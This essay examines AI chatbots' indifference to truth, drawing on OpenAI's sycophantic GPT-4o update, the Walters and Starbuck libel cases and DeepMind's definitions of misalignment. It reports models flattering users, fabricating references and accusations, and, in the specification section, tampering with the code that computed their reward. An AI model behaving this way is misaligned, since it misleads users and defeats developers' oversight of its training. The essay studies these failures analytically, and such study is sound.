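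OpenAI also has experts talk to each new model before release. Some of them felt that this one was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its written guidelines discouraged it, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the experts' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

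By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The record best fits ignorance for which OpenAI was to blame. OpenAI knew that sycophancy was a risk, had not built a test for it, and released the update despite its experts' unease. The evidence for recklessness is weaker, because a comment that a model feels slightly off doesn't make anyone aware of a serious danger. However, all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, and internal messages might show that people there knew more.

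The quick withdrawal is only weak evidence against indifference, because OpenAI was watching users' reactions that weekend, and a company that cared only about complaints might have acted just as fast. Stronger evidence comes from OpenAI's description of its release process, in which it used tests for hallucination and deception more to track overall progress than to block a launch directly. If a bad result on those tests couldn't stop a release, then in that respect the decision to release did not depend on whether the model's answers were true.

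OpenAI promised to change this by treating hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when other measurements look good. The best evidence that it kept its promise would be a release it delayed because the model made too many things up.

### A company and its engineers

A group can reach a position that none of its members holds, so OpenAI may not have cared about honesty even if all the engineers who worked on GPT-4o did.

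Suppose three managers have to decide whether to release the nurse's chatbot. Under the company's rules, they must hold it back if it often invents references and there is a cheap way to fix this.

| | Are invented references common? | Is there a cheap remedy? | Hold the chatbot back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

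None of the managers knowingly ignored a cheap remedy for a common fault. Anna thought nothing could be done, Ben thought there was little to fix, and Carla voted against the release. But most of them thought that invented references were common, most thought that a cheap remedy existed, and most voted to release, so anyone who read the minutes would conclude that the company had knowingly ignored one.

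Indifference can arise in the same way. One team may work hard to reduce hallucination while another sets release dates from user ratings, without looking at the first team's results. Everyone might care about the truth, but the release dates would still not depend on it. The company is indifferent in the sense that its release decisions don't depend on the truth, and we can learn this from its procedures without supposing that it has a mind of its own. But if indifference has to be somebody's attitude, nobody in this company has it.

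People are still responsible for the procedures they run. A manager who designs a release process with no accuracy check, or who notices that one is missing and does nothing, is responsible for the results even if she cares about the truth. Conversely, an engineer may not care whether references exist, while his company's reviewers catch every error he lets through.

### Reckless disregard

American libel law defines something close to indifference to truth. A public figure who sues over a damaging falsehood must prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or showed reckless disregard for whether it was true. Despite its name, actual malice has nothing to do with ill will. Most private individuals have to prove only negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care.

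Reckless disregard requires evidence that the defendant knew the statement was probably false, as the radio host Mark Walters acknowledged in his case against OpenAI (Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*). This is narrower than Frankfurt's notion. A columnist who prints whatever sounds good, and never wonders whether it is true, is a clear example of a bullshitter, but he may not know that any particular story is probably false. An editor who doubts a story but prints it under pressure from the owner meets the legal test, even though she cares about the truth.

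Courts also have to decide whose state of mind counts. The actual malice rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 case about an advertisement. The Supreme Court looked for the required state of mind in the people at the newspaper who were responsible for publishing the advertisement. Somebody handled everything that a newspaper printed in those days, but nobody at OpenAI reads ChatGPT's answers before its users do.

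### Walters v. OpenAI

On 3 May 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights website, used ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against the attorney general of Washington State. He pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. In a new conversation, he gave it only a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open links, but when he tried again it produced a summary. The summary described a lawsuit in which the foundation's founder accused Walters, its treasurer, of embezzling its money. No such case existed, and Walters had never been the treasurer. ChatGPT also made up the text of the complaint.

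Riehl established within about 90 minutes that the story was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for libel. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen repeated warnings and had caught ChatGPT inventing things before, would not have taken the output as fact. She also held that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and noted that he had conceded he suffered no actual damage.

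The second ground concerns OpenAI's attitude. Walters argued that the company was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up. Cason replied that a publisher isn't negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Otherwise, she reasoned, any company operating a language model would be strictly liable for every error, however much care it took. Walters had also produced no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently.

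Walters argued that OpenAI's own defence was evidence of actual malice. OpenAI had stressed its frequent warnings to users about errors, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers the least of anybody on Earth. Walters compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…", and wrote that it was hard to imagine a defendant more aware that it was circulating falsehoods.

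Cason required evidence about the specific answer Riehl received. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), a commentary that approves of the ruling, quotes her finding that there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this answer would probably be false. She also relied on OpenAI's expert, who had described the company's efforts to prevent such errors as industry-leading.

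The law professor Eric Goldman thinks the suit was terrible but doubts some of the court's reasoning. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he points out that Walters never tried to rebut the expert, and that a company as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which courts will judge it. He also reads the ruling as implying that any company that takes steps against hallucination automatically lacks actual malice. That would go too far, because a company can work hard on accuracy in general and still leave a particular falsehood in place after someone has pointed it out.

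### Error rates and single answers

Cason distinguishes between knowing that a model errs and knowing that a given answer is probably false. Suppose a chatbot gives ten million answers about people a day, and one in 10,000 contains a false accusation. Its maker can be practically certain that about 1,000 of tomorrow's answers will contain false accusations, yet each answer has only a 0.01% chance of containing one. If recklessness requires awareness that the particular answer is probably false, then, oddly, the company is never reckless, however many false accusations its chatbot produces.

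A newspaper rarely faces this problem because its editors consider stories one at a time. The company made its only real decision when it released the chatbot, and at that point it knew only the rate of false statements. To judge whether it was reckless, in the ordinary sense, we should ask whether that rate was too high given the benefits, and what lowering it would have required.

The legal test can also give different results depending on how we group the answers. If a chatbot errs in 5% of all its answers, a randomly chosen one is probably true. But the version of ChatGPT that Riehl used couldn't open web pages, so almost any summary it gave of a linked document it hadn't otherwise seen would be invented. An engineer who knew that it sometimes produced such summaries could have known that they were probably false without reading any of them. Likewise, once researchers had found that GPT-3.5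 fabricated more than half of its references in literature reviews, anyone could know that the next reference it gave in a similar review was more likely than not to be fake. A plaintiff with such evidence would have a better argument about the company's knowledge than Walters did.

A company also learns of particular falsehoods from complaints. Walters did not tell OpenAI about the error or ask for a correction before he sued. OpenAI argued that there was no evidence ChatGPT had ever repeated the story, although Walters and Riehl had tried to make it do so. Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*, a legal overview of such cases, advises future plaintiffs to collect proof of repeated errors and of notice to the company.

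### Two rulings against Google

Courts in 2026 have been less favourable to developers, though neither main ruling settles what Google knew or cared about. In June, the Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, had associated the publishers with scams. According to the report quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026), the software had confused the publishers with other companies and drawn connections that none of the linked pages made.

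Google argued that users could check the links and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this, holding that someone liable for a statement normally stays liable even if it can be disproved. It treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they went beyond the search results. On this reasoning, Google is responsible because the statements were its own, whether or not anyone there was indifferent to the truth. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported that Google is contesting the decision.

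The publishers had sent Google a formal demand to stop, and by this account it didn't respond appropriately. That response is more direct evidence of Google's attitude than the original error, because before the letter the company could say it didn't know about these particular falsehoods. Its failure to act afterwards might reflect indifference, recklessness or a slow legal department. To tell which, we would need to know who read the letter and what they did.

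In July, a Delaware court let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a libel suit over false accusations generated by Google's AI products, including that he had committed serious crimes. Google doesn't claim the accusations were true. The court distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia judge ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas in Delaware a claim survives the first stage if the alleged facts are merely conceivable. The court left the question of what effect Google's disclaimers have for later.

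Some of the evidence in this case comes from the chatbot. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted to giving false statements about him to exactly 2,843,917 users (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him*, 2026). Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a program that, by his own account, constantly made things up. The judge replied that at this stage she couldn't assume the program never told the truth. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026), the legal scholar Clay Calvert calls Starbuck's theory for proving actual malice "sensational" and asks what happens when a chatbot allegedly "rats out its maker".

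Such testimony deserves very little weight unless the company's records confirm it. The figure's precision doesn't make it credible, since chatbots can also give page numbers for references they invent. A chatbot's account of what its maker knew is based on the facts only if the chatbot has access to them, and nothing in an ordinary conversation shows that it does. Emails, test results and the response to complaints would be far better evidence of what Google knew.

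### Careless speech

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute think existing law doesn't address the main harm. Libel law protects people harmed by a falsehood, but it doesn't cover the small errors, omissions and overconfident simplifications that only an expert would notice, which may gradually corrupt science, education and public knowledge. They call such output *careless speech*, meaning speech that lacks appropriate care for truth.

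To count as careless speech, a model's text must respond to a factual request and sound authoritative. It must also have at least one of several faults, such as a false statement, a one-sided choice of sources, missing context, no sign of uncertainty, or a reference that doesn't support the claim. The nurse's invented article clearly meets these conditions.

Wachter and colleagues argue that Frankfurt's description of bullshit might fit a language model with no training in truthfulness. But they don't simply call a current assistant's output bullshit, because developers train the assistant partly to be truthful, so it is not entirely unconcerned with truth. They also deny that a model itself can be careless. Care is a human quality, they argue, and careless speech results from the decisions of the companies that provide the models.

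The definition doesn't fit that last claim well. A missing reference is one of the listed faults, so a chatbot that correctly names Paris as the capital of France without giving a source has produced careless speech, but it would be strange to call its maker careless. Wachter and colleagues also hold that language models inevitably produce careless speech because of their design. If so, even a company that took every possible precaution would release a model that produces it, and that company could be called careless only if releasing a language model is careless in itself. Cason found the same difficulty in Walters's argument about negligence.

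Their proposal avoids it by asking companies to minimise careless speech instead of eliminating it. According to the University of Oxford's *Large language models pose risk to society and need tighter regulation* (2024), the duty would require companies to be open about their training data and their models' limits, explain how they fine-tune the models, and build in fact checking and confidence scores. Wachter and colleagues found only limited duties of this kind in European law, mostly for particular professions and public bodies. They think the most promising precedent is a German case in which a court held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

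The main advantage of a duty to take precautions is that it doesn't depend on anyone's attitude. A regulator can check whether a chatbot displays confidence scores without finding out what its makers cared about. Such a duty also changes what companies gain from caring about truth. Wachter complains that current incentives encourage companies to reduce their liability and increase their profits rather than make their models more truthful, but the AEI commentary argues that *Walters* rewards them both for warning users and for reducing errors. Both are partly right. Cason relied on OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors as well as its warnings, but a warning costs much less than a more accurate model, and her first ground required no improvement in the model. It was that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact, given the warnings and the circumstances that made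 the error easy to spot.

Disclaimers may also lose their legal force. In *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, Tedone (2026) expects courts to find it harder to assume that users disbelieve chatbots as people come to rely on them at work. The nurse has only the chatbot's answer, while Riehl had the real complaint and knew ChatGPT's faults from experience.

European data protection law already requires organisations that process personal data to take reasonable steps to correct or erase what is wrong. The privacy group noyb has brought complaints against OpenAI on this basis, including one in 2025 about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of his own children. The duty applies whether or not a company cares about accuracy, but it covers only information about people. It might help a researcher whose name appears on a paper she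 never wrote, but not the nurse who wanted to read it.

### Whether blaming the model protects its makers

In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater warn that attributing agency to chatbots may shift blame away from the people who program and use them. They object to the word "hallucination" for this reason, but their own term carries a similar risk, because bullshitting is also something people do.

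According to Walters, OpenAI maintained that it had made no statements about him and so had nothing to retract. He objected that if the law requires a guilty person at the company, and a machine writes every answer without human involvement, the company can publish any libel it likes. If ChatGPT can't be held responsible for a statement, and OpenAI never made one, nobody is responsible for an accusation that could ruin someone.

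The worry is justified as long as people assume that only one party can be at fault. A dog that bites a child may well be aggressive, but saying so doesn't excuse the owner who let it off the lead. Similarly, if researchers find that a network disregards what it has registered about the truth, a court can still order the company to pay. The Munich court attributed the false summaries to Google without ruling on how its model works internally. American law may allow something similar. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues that Section 230, the statute that shields websites from liability for what other people post, doesn't protect a company whose own program composes the accusation.

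Knowing that a chatbot will make errors doesn't establish that the company releasing it is indifferent to truth. Surgeons know that some of their operations will fail, and hospitals publish the figures, but nobody infers that surgeons don't care whether their patients live. People who care about an outcome can still risk it for the sake of something else, and a company may sincerely believe that a chatbot that sometimes makes mistakes is worth having. A particular company may still be indifferent, but showing this takes more evidence than its knowledge of the errors.

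The comparison also suggests what care would look like. A surgeon tells a patient when their particular operation is riskier than most, as well as warning that any operation can go wrong. Chatbot companies mostly give the same warning with every answer, although their models often have some information about which answers are doubtful. The clerk who copied the damp parish register could have written on the cover that some dates were guesses, but a careful clerk would have marked which ones. Small print that appears under every answer doesn't help the nurse work out which of her references to look up first.

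## Is the result misalignment, a mistake or a failure of specification?

A company that wants its chatbot to stop inventing articles has to work out what kind of failure this is. AI safety researchers have names for several kinds, but indifference to truth doesn't fit any of them exactly.

### Knowledge and intent

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misalignment and mistakes. *Misalignment* occurs when an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, for example by giving confident answers that pass human checks but that it knows are wrong. A *mistake* occurs when a short series of outputs directly causes harm, but the system didn't know that they would have harmful consequences the developer didn't intend. For instance, a system running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because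 it didn't know the line needed maintenance.

By these definitions, the nurse's article is a mistake if nothing in the network distinguished the invented title from a real one. Because the company wanted real references, it looks like misalignment if the network contained a signal that it had no such article and produced a title anyway.

Shah and colleagues wrote these definitions to address harm on a scale that would significantly damage humanity. They set mistakes aside because they expect ordinary safety engineering to keep severe harm from mistakes very unlikely. However, their examples include biased loan decisions and flattering opinions, so it is fair to try the definitions on everyday failures, such as those in nurses' essays.

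Read strictly, "knowingly" requires the chatbot to know that the article doesn't exist, that naming it will do harm, and that its developer wouldn't want this. The last condition is hard for any system trained on approval to meet, because rewards are part of the system's evidence about what its developer wants. The assistant in the simulated shop earned rewards for telling customers that microwaves had a button. If it represented its developers' wishes at all, it may well have represented the developers as wanting it to say this, in which case it couldn't knowingly have acted against their intent.

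### A wider sense of "knowing"

Shah and colleagues avoid this result by using "know" very broadly. In a footnote, they include cases where a model has learned an "instinctive" bias, or has learned through training to "honestly believe" that its developer is wrong and that some harmful action is good.

Their fuller definition counts behaviour as misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. The system needn't be able to put the factor into words; it is enough if researchers could train a probe to predict it from the network's activations. An *extrinsic* reason lies in the system's surroundings. If a chatbot jokes about death to someone at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the joke is a mistake.

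Sycophancy is one of their examples of misalignment. In an experiment they cite, when a user asked for comments on an argument and mentioned that he liked or disliked it, the model's verdict matched his view 80% of the time. They suggest two intrinsic reasons. Raters may have given better feedback to answers that matched their own views, and some part of the network may infer the user's feelings and adjust the verdict to match. They add that such a model isn't evaluating whether the argument is correct.

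This definition fits indifference to truth much better than the short one. It requires only that something in the network makes the verdict follow the user's feelings, and that the designers wouldn't endorse this. The network doesn't have to detect that its verdict is wrong.

But the fuller definition also covers failures that look like ordinary mistakes. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write because a check inside the network failed, and no designer would endorse the check's effect on that answer. So the error counts as misalignment, although it resembles running out of petrol because of a faulty gauge. Shah and colleagues themselves classify a similar failure as a mistake. An AI system suggested adding glue to a pizza to hold the cheese on because it didn't recognise a joke. Yet a tendency to take jokes literally must also lie in the system or its training.

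Most false answers are hard to classify because they occur for both extrinsic and intrinsic reasons. Nobody gave the nurse's chatbot a list of what the journal had published, which is an extrinsic reason. The chatbot also tended to name an article whenever someone asked for one, which is an intrinsic reason. Removing either might have prevented the false reference, so the classification depends on which one we treat as *the* reason.

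### Information left unused

Suppose a pharmacist has a patient's allergies on file but hands him a drug without checking the file. She doesn't know the drug will hurt him, so she doesn't hurt him knowingly, but her position differs from that of a pharmacist who has no file. A network that has information about whether an article exists but doesn't use it would resemble the first pharmacist.

The short definition doesn't clearly classify such a network, because it doesn't settle whether having information amounts to knowing it. The probe test is less helpful than it seems, because if the network doesn't use the information, the information isn't among the reasons for its answer, however accurately a probe can read it. The reason is whatever produced the answer, such as a habit of supplying what users ask for. To apply the fuller definition, researchers would need a probe for that habit, since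 a probe for the truth would detect only information that played no part in the answer.

Shah and colleagues group risks by the remedies that work against them, so we can also ask which remedies would work against indifference. For mistakes, which come from a lack of ability or information, they recommend making systems more capable, checking their actions before they take effect and introducing them in stages. More information is little use to a pharmacist who doesn't open files. For misalignment, they recommend better oversight during training and, in case that fails, limiting the model's access and monitoring its work as if it were an untrusted insider. They describe the misaligned AI as an adversary. An indifferent chatbot has no plan to hide, but better oversight could still help, because a marker who looks up references can reward the chatbot for using the information it has. The most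 useful remedies for indifference therefore come from both lists.

Both definitions also require harm, so they don't cover a reference that happens to be real and useful, even though indifference to truth can produce true answers too.

### Three meanings of "specification"

Researchers also classify failures by their cause. A *specification failure* is a mismatch between what developers want and what their training objective rewards or their written rules require. Shah and colleagues use the related term *specification gaming* when a flawed reward or flawed training data give the system incentives that conflict with its designers' wishes. They contrast it with *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns an unintended goal that fits its training data but leads to bad outputs in new situations.

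The shop assistant is a clear case of specification failure, because its reward measured the customer's satisfaction before he had opened the box. For a case of misgeneralisation, suppose that developers train a chatbot to recommend articles, look up every reference it gives and reward only the real ones. All the training questions are about famous topics, so the chatbot always knows of an article to name. It may learn to give a reference whenever someone asks, and then invent one for the nurse. The reward never favoured an invented article, but the training included no questions for which the chatbot should have declined to give a reference.

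A useful test is to ask how the reward would have scored the bad answer. The markers who looked up references would have rejected the nurse's article, so their reward was right and the chatbot generalised badly from it. The shop's customers would have kept approving false claims about microwaves, so that reward was wrong. The test isn't always decisive, because one could argue that training questions with no obscure topics are themselves a faulty specification. Shah and colleagues accept that misgeneralisation can arise when a specification is compatible with several goals.

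One system can also show both. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which models were trained in settings that rewarded flattery and other small tricks. These models occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their reward. The flattery was rewarded directly, but the tampering extended that behaviour to a new situation.

"Specification" is also ambiguous. It can mean the developers' wishes, the rules they have written down, or the reward they use in training. A company may want its chatbot to admit doubt but write a rule that mentions only accuracy. It may also write a good rule against flattery but then use users' ratings as the reward. A chatbot that flatters users to get higher ratings meets the specification in the sense of the reward but violates it in the sense of the rules. Anyone who calls an invented article a specification failure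 therefore needs to say, for example, whether the rules failed to match the developers' wishes or the reward failed to match the rules.

### Rules on honesty and rewards for pleasing

OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the rules as a target, usually up to three months ahead of the present, rather than a claim that current models obey them. The rules make truthfulness a default that only an explicit instruction can override. Models should be polite, but they should not tell white lies that amount to flattery and work against the user's interests.

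The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a firmer rule against stating falsehoods than against sounding too sure of a guess. The blogger thezvi lists the rules and their levels of authority in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The rules against lying, sycophancy and factual errors were at the same level, but the rule about expressing uncertainty was at a lower one, and OpenAI lets the context of a conversation shift rules at that level without an explicit instruction. The nurse's article breaks both kinds of rule, because the chatbot presented a wrong guess as fact.

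OpenAI has since added to the rules, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). An update on 18 August clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one in a question about the day a prime minister fell in a pond. It also added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A chatbot without access to a library catalogue could easily break that rule.

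OpenAI says it doesn't want its models to flatter people or make things up, but its rewards have sometimes favoured other behaviour. In its February 2025 rules, reported by The Decoder, OpenAI promised models that would act like a "firm sounding board" and not like "a sponge that doles out praise". About two months later, OpenAI released a flattering GPT-4o update, trained with a reward that included users' ratings.

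OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from its rules. Training may lag behind a change in the rules, it may accidentally teach the opposite of a rule, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Accidentally teaching the opposite of a rule is a specification failure, and giving right answers for the wrong reasons can lead to goal misgeneralisation.

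When training has taught a model something contrary to the rules, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and works to change either the behaviour or the rules until they match. This is reasonable, since a rule may be badly written, but it means OpenAI can remove a mismatch without changing the behaviour.

A company's wishes needn't be consistent either. OpenAI (2025) opens the October version of its rules with three aims, which are to release models that empower people, to prevent serious harm, and to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. A vague answer might protect the company but disappoint a user who needed a clear one, and it would be hard to decide whether that went against the company's intent.

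OpenAI also uses "misalignment" more loosely than Google DeepMind does. The April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists "misaligned goals" as a category of risk and includes simple misunderstandings in it, such as an assistant deleting all the files when asked to clean up a user's desktop. The category doesn't require the assistant to know what it is doing, so it would cover an assistant that deleted the files without knowing that the user wanted them. By Google DeepMind's short definition, that assistant would probably have made a mistake.

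### Cause and result

Shah and colleagues name specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation as the two possible sources of misalignment. If that is right, a specification failure can cause misalignment, so someone who blames one need not disagree with someone who blames the other.

A faulty specification can also lead to mistakes, so the connection is looser than this comparison suggests. Suppose a base model repeats the knuckle myth because most of its training texts do, and nothing in the network marks the myth as false. The specification was at fault, but the model isn't knowingly misleading anyone, so its output is a mistake by the short definition.

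The fault may well be the developer's if a model did exactly what its training rewarded, but the model can still be misaligned. A salesman may do just what his commission scheme pays him for and still not do what his firm wants, if it wants customers to get honest advice. Replacing the scheme won't immediately change his habits. Similarly, correcting a reward does nothing to a network that customers are already using until the company trains it again. "Specification failure" and "misalignment" can therefore both apply, the first to the training the company has to correct and the second to the network it has released.

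Shah and colleagues argue that examining the model is enough to assess whether it is misaligned, at least on particular inputs, because the specification is a property of the model. This is hard to accept because their definition depends on what the designers would endorse, which no study of the network can settle. Studying the network may not even show what its developers rewarded, as with the model that added verses its trainers had never rewarded. An inspector with perfect tools could find that a network's verdicts change with its users' feelings, but to decide whether this was misalignment, she would still have to find out what the company wanted.

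### A faulty picture of what earns approval

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) attribute sycophancy and confabulation only partly to the reward. They argue that both can persist because the system has a faulty model of what gets rewarded, even when honesty earns more approval than flattery.

Their argument concerns a system that chooses between agreeing with a user who is wrong and honestly correcting him. People approve of agreement with probability p_S and of honesty with probability p_H, but the system doesn't know these numbers. It assumes that if agreement earns approval with probability θ, honesty earns it with probability 1 − θ. It therefore can't represent a world in which people like both. It estimates θ from the reactions to its own answers. If it agrees with users a share π of the time, its best estimate is

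θ = π · p_S + (1 − π) · (1 − p_H)

It then agrees if θ is above 1/2 and is honest if θ is below 1/2.

Suppose people approve of 60% of flattering answers and 80% of honest ones. A system that always agrees gets approval 60% of the time, so it sets θ at 0.6 and infers that honesty would earn approval only 40% of the time. It therefore keeps agreeing and never corrects its error. A system that is always honest sets θ at 0.2 and stays honest. A system that agrees more than 75% of the time will settle into flattery, and one that agrees less often will settle into honesty.

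If people approve of only 30% of flattering answers and 40% of honest ones, each choice makes the other look better, and the system keeps switching. In this theory, honesty is the only behaviour that can last if and only if

p_H > 1/2 > p_S

A system that accurately predicted people's reactions would need only p_H > p_S. Xu and colleagues apply the same mathematics to confabulation, replacing agreement with a fluent falsehood and honesty with a truthful but perhaps less polished answer.

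The researchers tested the theory on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and a version of DeepSeek-V3.2. In each trial, a model responded 50 times to users who had made factual errors, and it could see its ten most recent results. The researchers tried 100 combinations of the probabilities that users would approve of honesty and of flattery. The models behaved much as the theory predicts. They were nearly always honest when honesty usually earned approval and flattery usually didn't. When users usually approved of both, the results varied widely, and some models settled into flattery. The models switched between honesty and flattery most often when users usually approved of neither.

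These experiments are weak evidence about how commercial assistants became sycophantic, because the networks' weights never changed and the models were responding to a record of results in their prompts. RLHF doesn't require the model to have any theory of its raters. In the formula for its optimum, rewards affect the odds between two answers only through their difference, so 50% has no special importance. The threshold comes from the assumption that the two probabilities add up to one. A similar trap can still arise in ordinary training for a simpler reason. If a model almost never gives an honest answer, training will rarely sample one and so will rarely reinforce it, even if it would score better.

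Xu and colleagues use "misspecification" in another sense, for the system's own assumptions about feedback, which are not part of what its developers specified. They also claim that these failures are rational behaviour rather than errors, but the behaviour is rational only given a false belief, which is itself an error. The error is about people's reactions, not the user's question, so a system with this false belief could recognise that the user is wrong and still flatter him because it expects flattery to be rewarded. By the fuller Google DeepMind definition, that would be misalignment, since the faulty belief is inside the system and the designers presumably wouldn't endorse its effects.

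### Four cases

The table applies both Google DeepMind definitions to two versions of the nurse's article and two cases of flattery. In the case where the rules forbid the flattery, the company doesn't recognise the problem before release, which is what OpenAI's account suggests happened with GPT-4o. The last case involves an imagined company whose tests show that a new model flatters people more and that they return to it more often. The managers read both results and release the model.

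| Case | Short definition | Fuller definition | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented article, no internal warning | Mistake | Mistake if missing information explains it; misalignment if a trained habit of guessing does | Facts that are rare in the training text, or rewards that favour guessing |
| Invented article, internal warning disregarded | Misalignment, if registering the warning counts as knowing | Misalignment | Rewards for always answering, or caution that didn't carry over to new topics |
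| Trained flattery that the written rules forbid | Misalignment, if the network knows that the flattery is harmful and unwanted | Misalignment | A reward that conflicts with the rules |
| Flattery that the developer knew of and released | Perhaps neither, because it may not be against the developer's intent | Depends on whether the developer would endorse the reasons for it | A reward that matches what the developer accepts |

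Researchers who looked inside the network to classify the nurse's article might find only weak signs of doubt, much as the pharmacist might only half remember something about an allergy. Anyone applying the short definition has to turn such differences of degree into a yes or a no.

### When the developer doesn't mind

If misalignment means acting against the developer's intent, two identical models can differ in whether they are misaligned. Suppose two companies each release the same network, which flatters its users. One company spent a year trying to remove the flattery and failed, while the other noticed it and didn't mind. By this definition, the first company's model is misaligned, but the second company's indifference may mean that its model is not, even though it gives users the same false praise.

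A company could even make a misaligned model aligned without changing it. The first company's model would become aligned if the managers gave up and decided that the flattery was acceptable.

One reply is that alignment is a relation between a model and its developer's aims, so it can be lost when the aims change, just as a key stops fitting when the lock is changed. On this view, a model that serves a careless company is aligned with that company, and critics should direct their complaints at the company. That seems right when a developer actively wants the flattery. If managers order their engineers to make a chatbot flatter people so that they keep using it longer, the chatbot does what its makers intend, and calling it misaligned would hide the fact that the managers chose the harm.

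But the managers in the last case gave no such order. They expected the flattery and tolerated it without intending it. Similarly, a landlord who neglects a leaking roof doesn't intend his tenants to get wet, but he also doesn't intend to keep them dry, or at least not enough to fix it. The puzzle arises when developers, like this landlord, have no intention either way.

Shah and colleagues' wording varies on this point. Their main definition requires harm *against* the developer's intent, a diagram describes misalignment as actions that the system knows the developer *didn't intend*, and the fuller definition refers to reasons that the designers *would not endorse*. For a developer who wants honest answers, all three give the same result. The managers who put up with flattery didn't intend it, but the model isn't acting against their intent either. Whether they would endorse the flattery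 depends on who asks. They might defend it to the board as good for business, but they would probably disown it to a journalist.

It is also unclear whose intent counts when two companies are involved. A shop might build its assistant on OpenAI's model and tell it to praise whatever the customer is looking at. The shop could want that praise even if it goes against OpenAI's wishes.

The other categories in Shah and colleagues' scheme don't cover these cases. They define misuse as harm that a *user* deliberately causes, which excludes harm that a developer tolerates. Structural risks are harms that no change to one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would have prevented, but a single manager with the power to block the release could have prevented this harm. Shah and colleagues don't claim that their categories cover everything, so this gap doesn't contradict their scheme.

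### Repairing the definition

The smallest fix would be to adopt the diagram's wording, so that a system is misaligned when it knowingly causes harm that its developer *didn't intend*. The tolerated flattery would then count as misalignment, but so would some good behaviour. A chatbot that truthfully tells a man his business plan will fail may register that he will be upset. Its developer didn't intend to upset him, but would still want the chatbot to give that answer.

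The phrase "would not endorse" handles the business plan correctly, because the developer would endorse the honest answer and the reasons for it. It handles the tolerated flattery correctly only if we ask what the managers would endorse after properly considering the users' interests, rather than what they accepted to meet a deadline. However, a standard based on ideal managers no longer describes the actual developer's intent and is closer to a judgement about what a decent company would want.

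The written rules are easier to check. By this standard, a model is misaligned if it breaks its developer's published rules, even if managers privately accept the behaviour. OpenAI argues that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. A company that tolerated flattery its rules forbade could not call its model aligned unless it publicly changed the rules. The drawbacks are that the rules may be bad or may not cover a subject, and that they change. OpenAI clarified its rules on false premises on 18 August 2026, so a model it released that July might have begun to break them that day without any change in its answers. Also, a model could not be misaligned by this standard if its developer had published no rules.

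A third standard is the interests of the person asking. The nurse wanted an article she could read, and a chatbot that gave her an invented one failed her, whatever its makers wanted or wrote. This standard fits the usual complaint about flattery and made-up answers better than the developer's intent does. It doesn't work as a general definition of alignment, because users sometimes want help with crimes, and a chatbot that refuses them is working correctly. It works best for sincere questions of fact, where people rarely want a false answer, even if they may enjoy getting one.

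These standards are compatible as long as people who call a model misaligned say what it is misaligned with. The model in the fourth case may be aligned with its managers' priorities but misaligned with the company's published rules and its users' interests. The managers' indifference then shows up as a conflict between what the company has written and what it is willing to release.

The word "knowingly" must be changed separately, because a different standard still wouldn't cover the pharmacist who left the file closed. Researchers could add a category of *disregard*, between knowledge and ignorance, for networks whose answers don't depend on what they have registered about the truth. They could apply it without deciding whether the network really knows anything or asking what the developer intended. The category would cover true answers as well as false ones.
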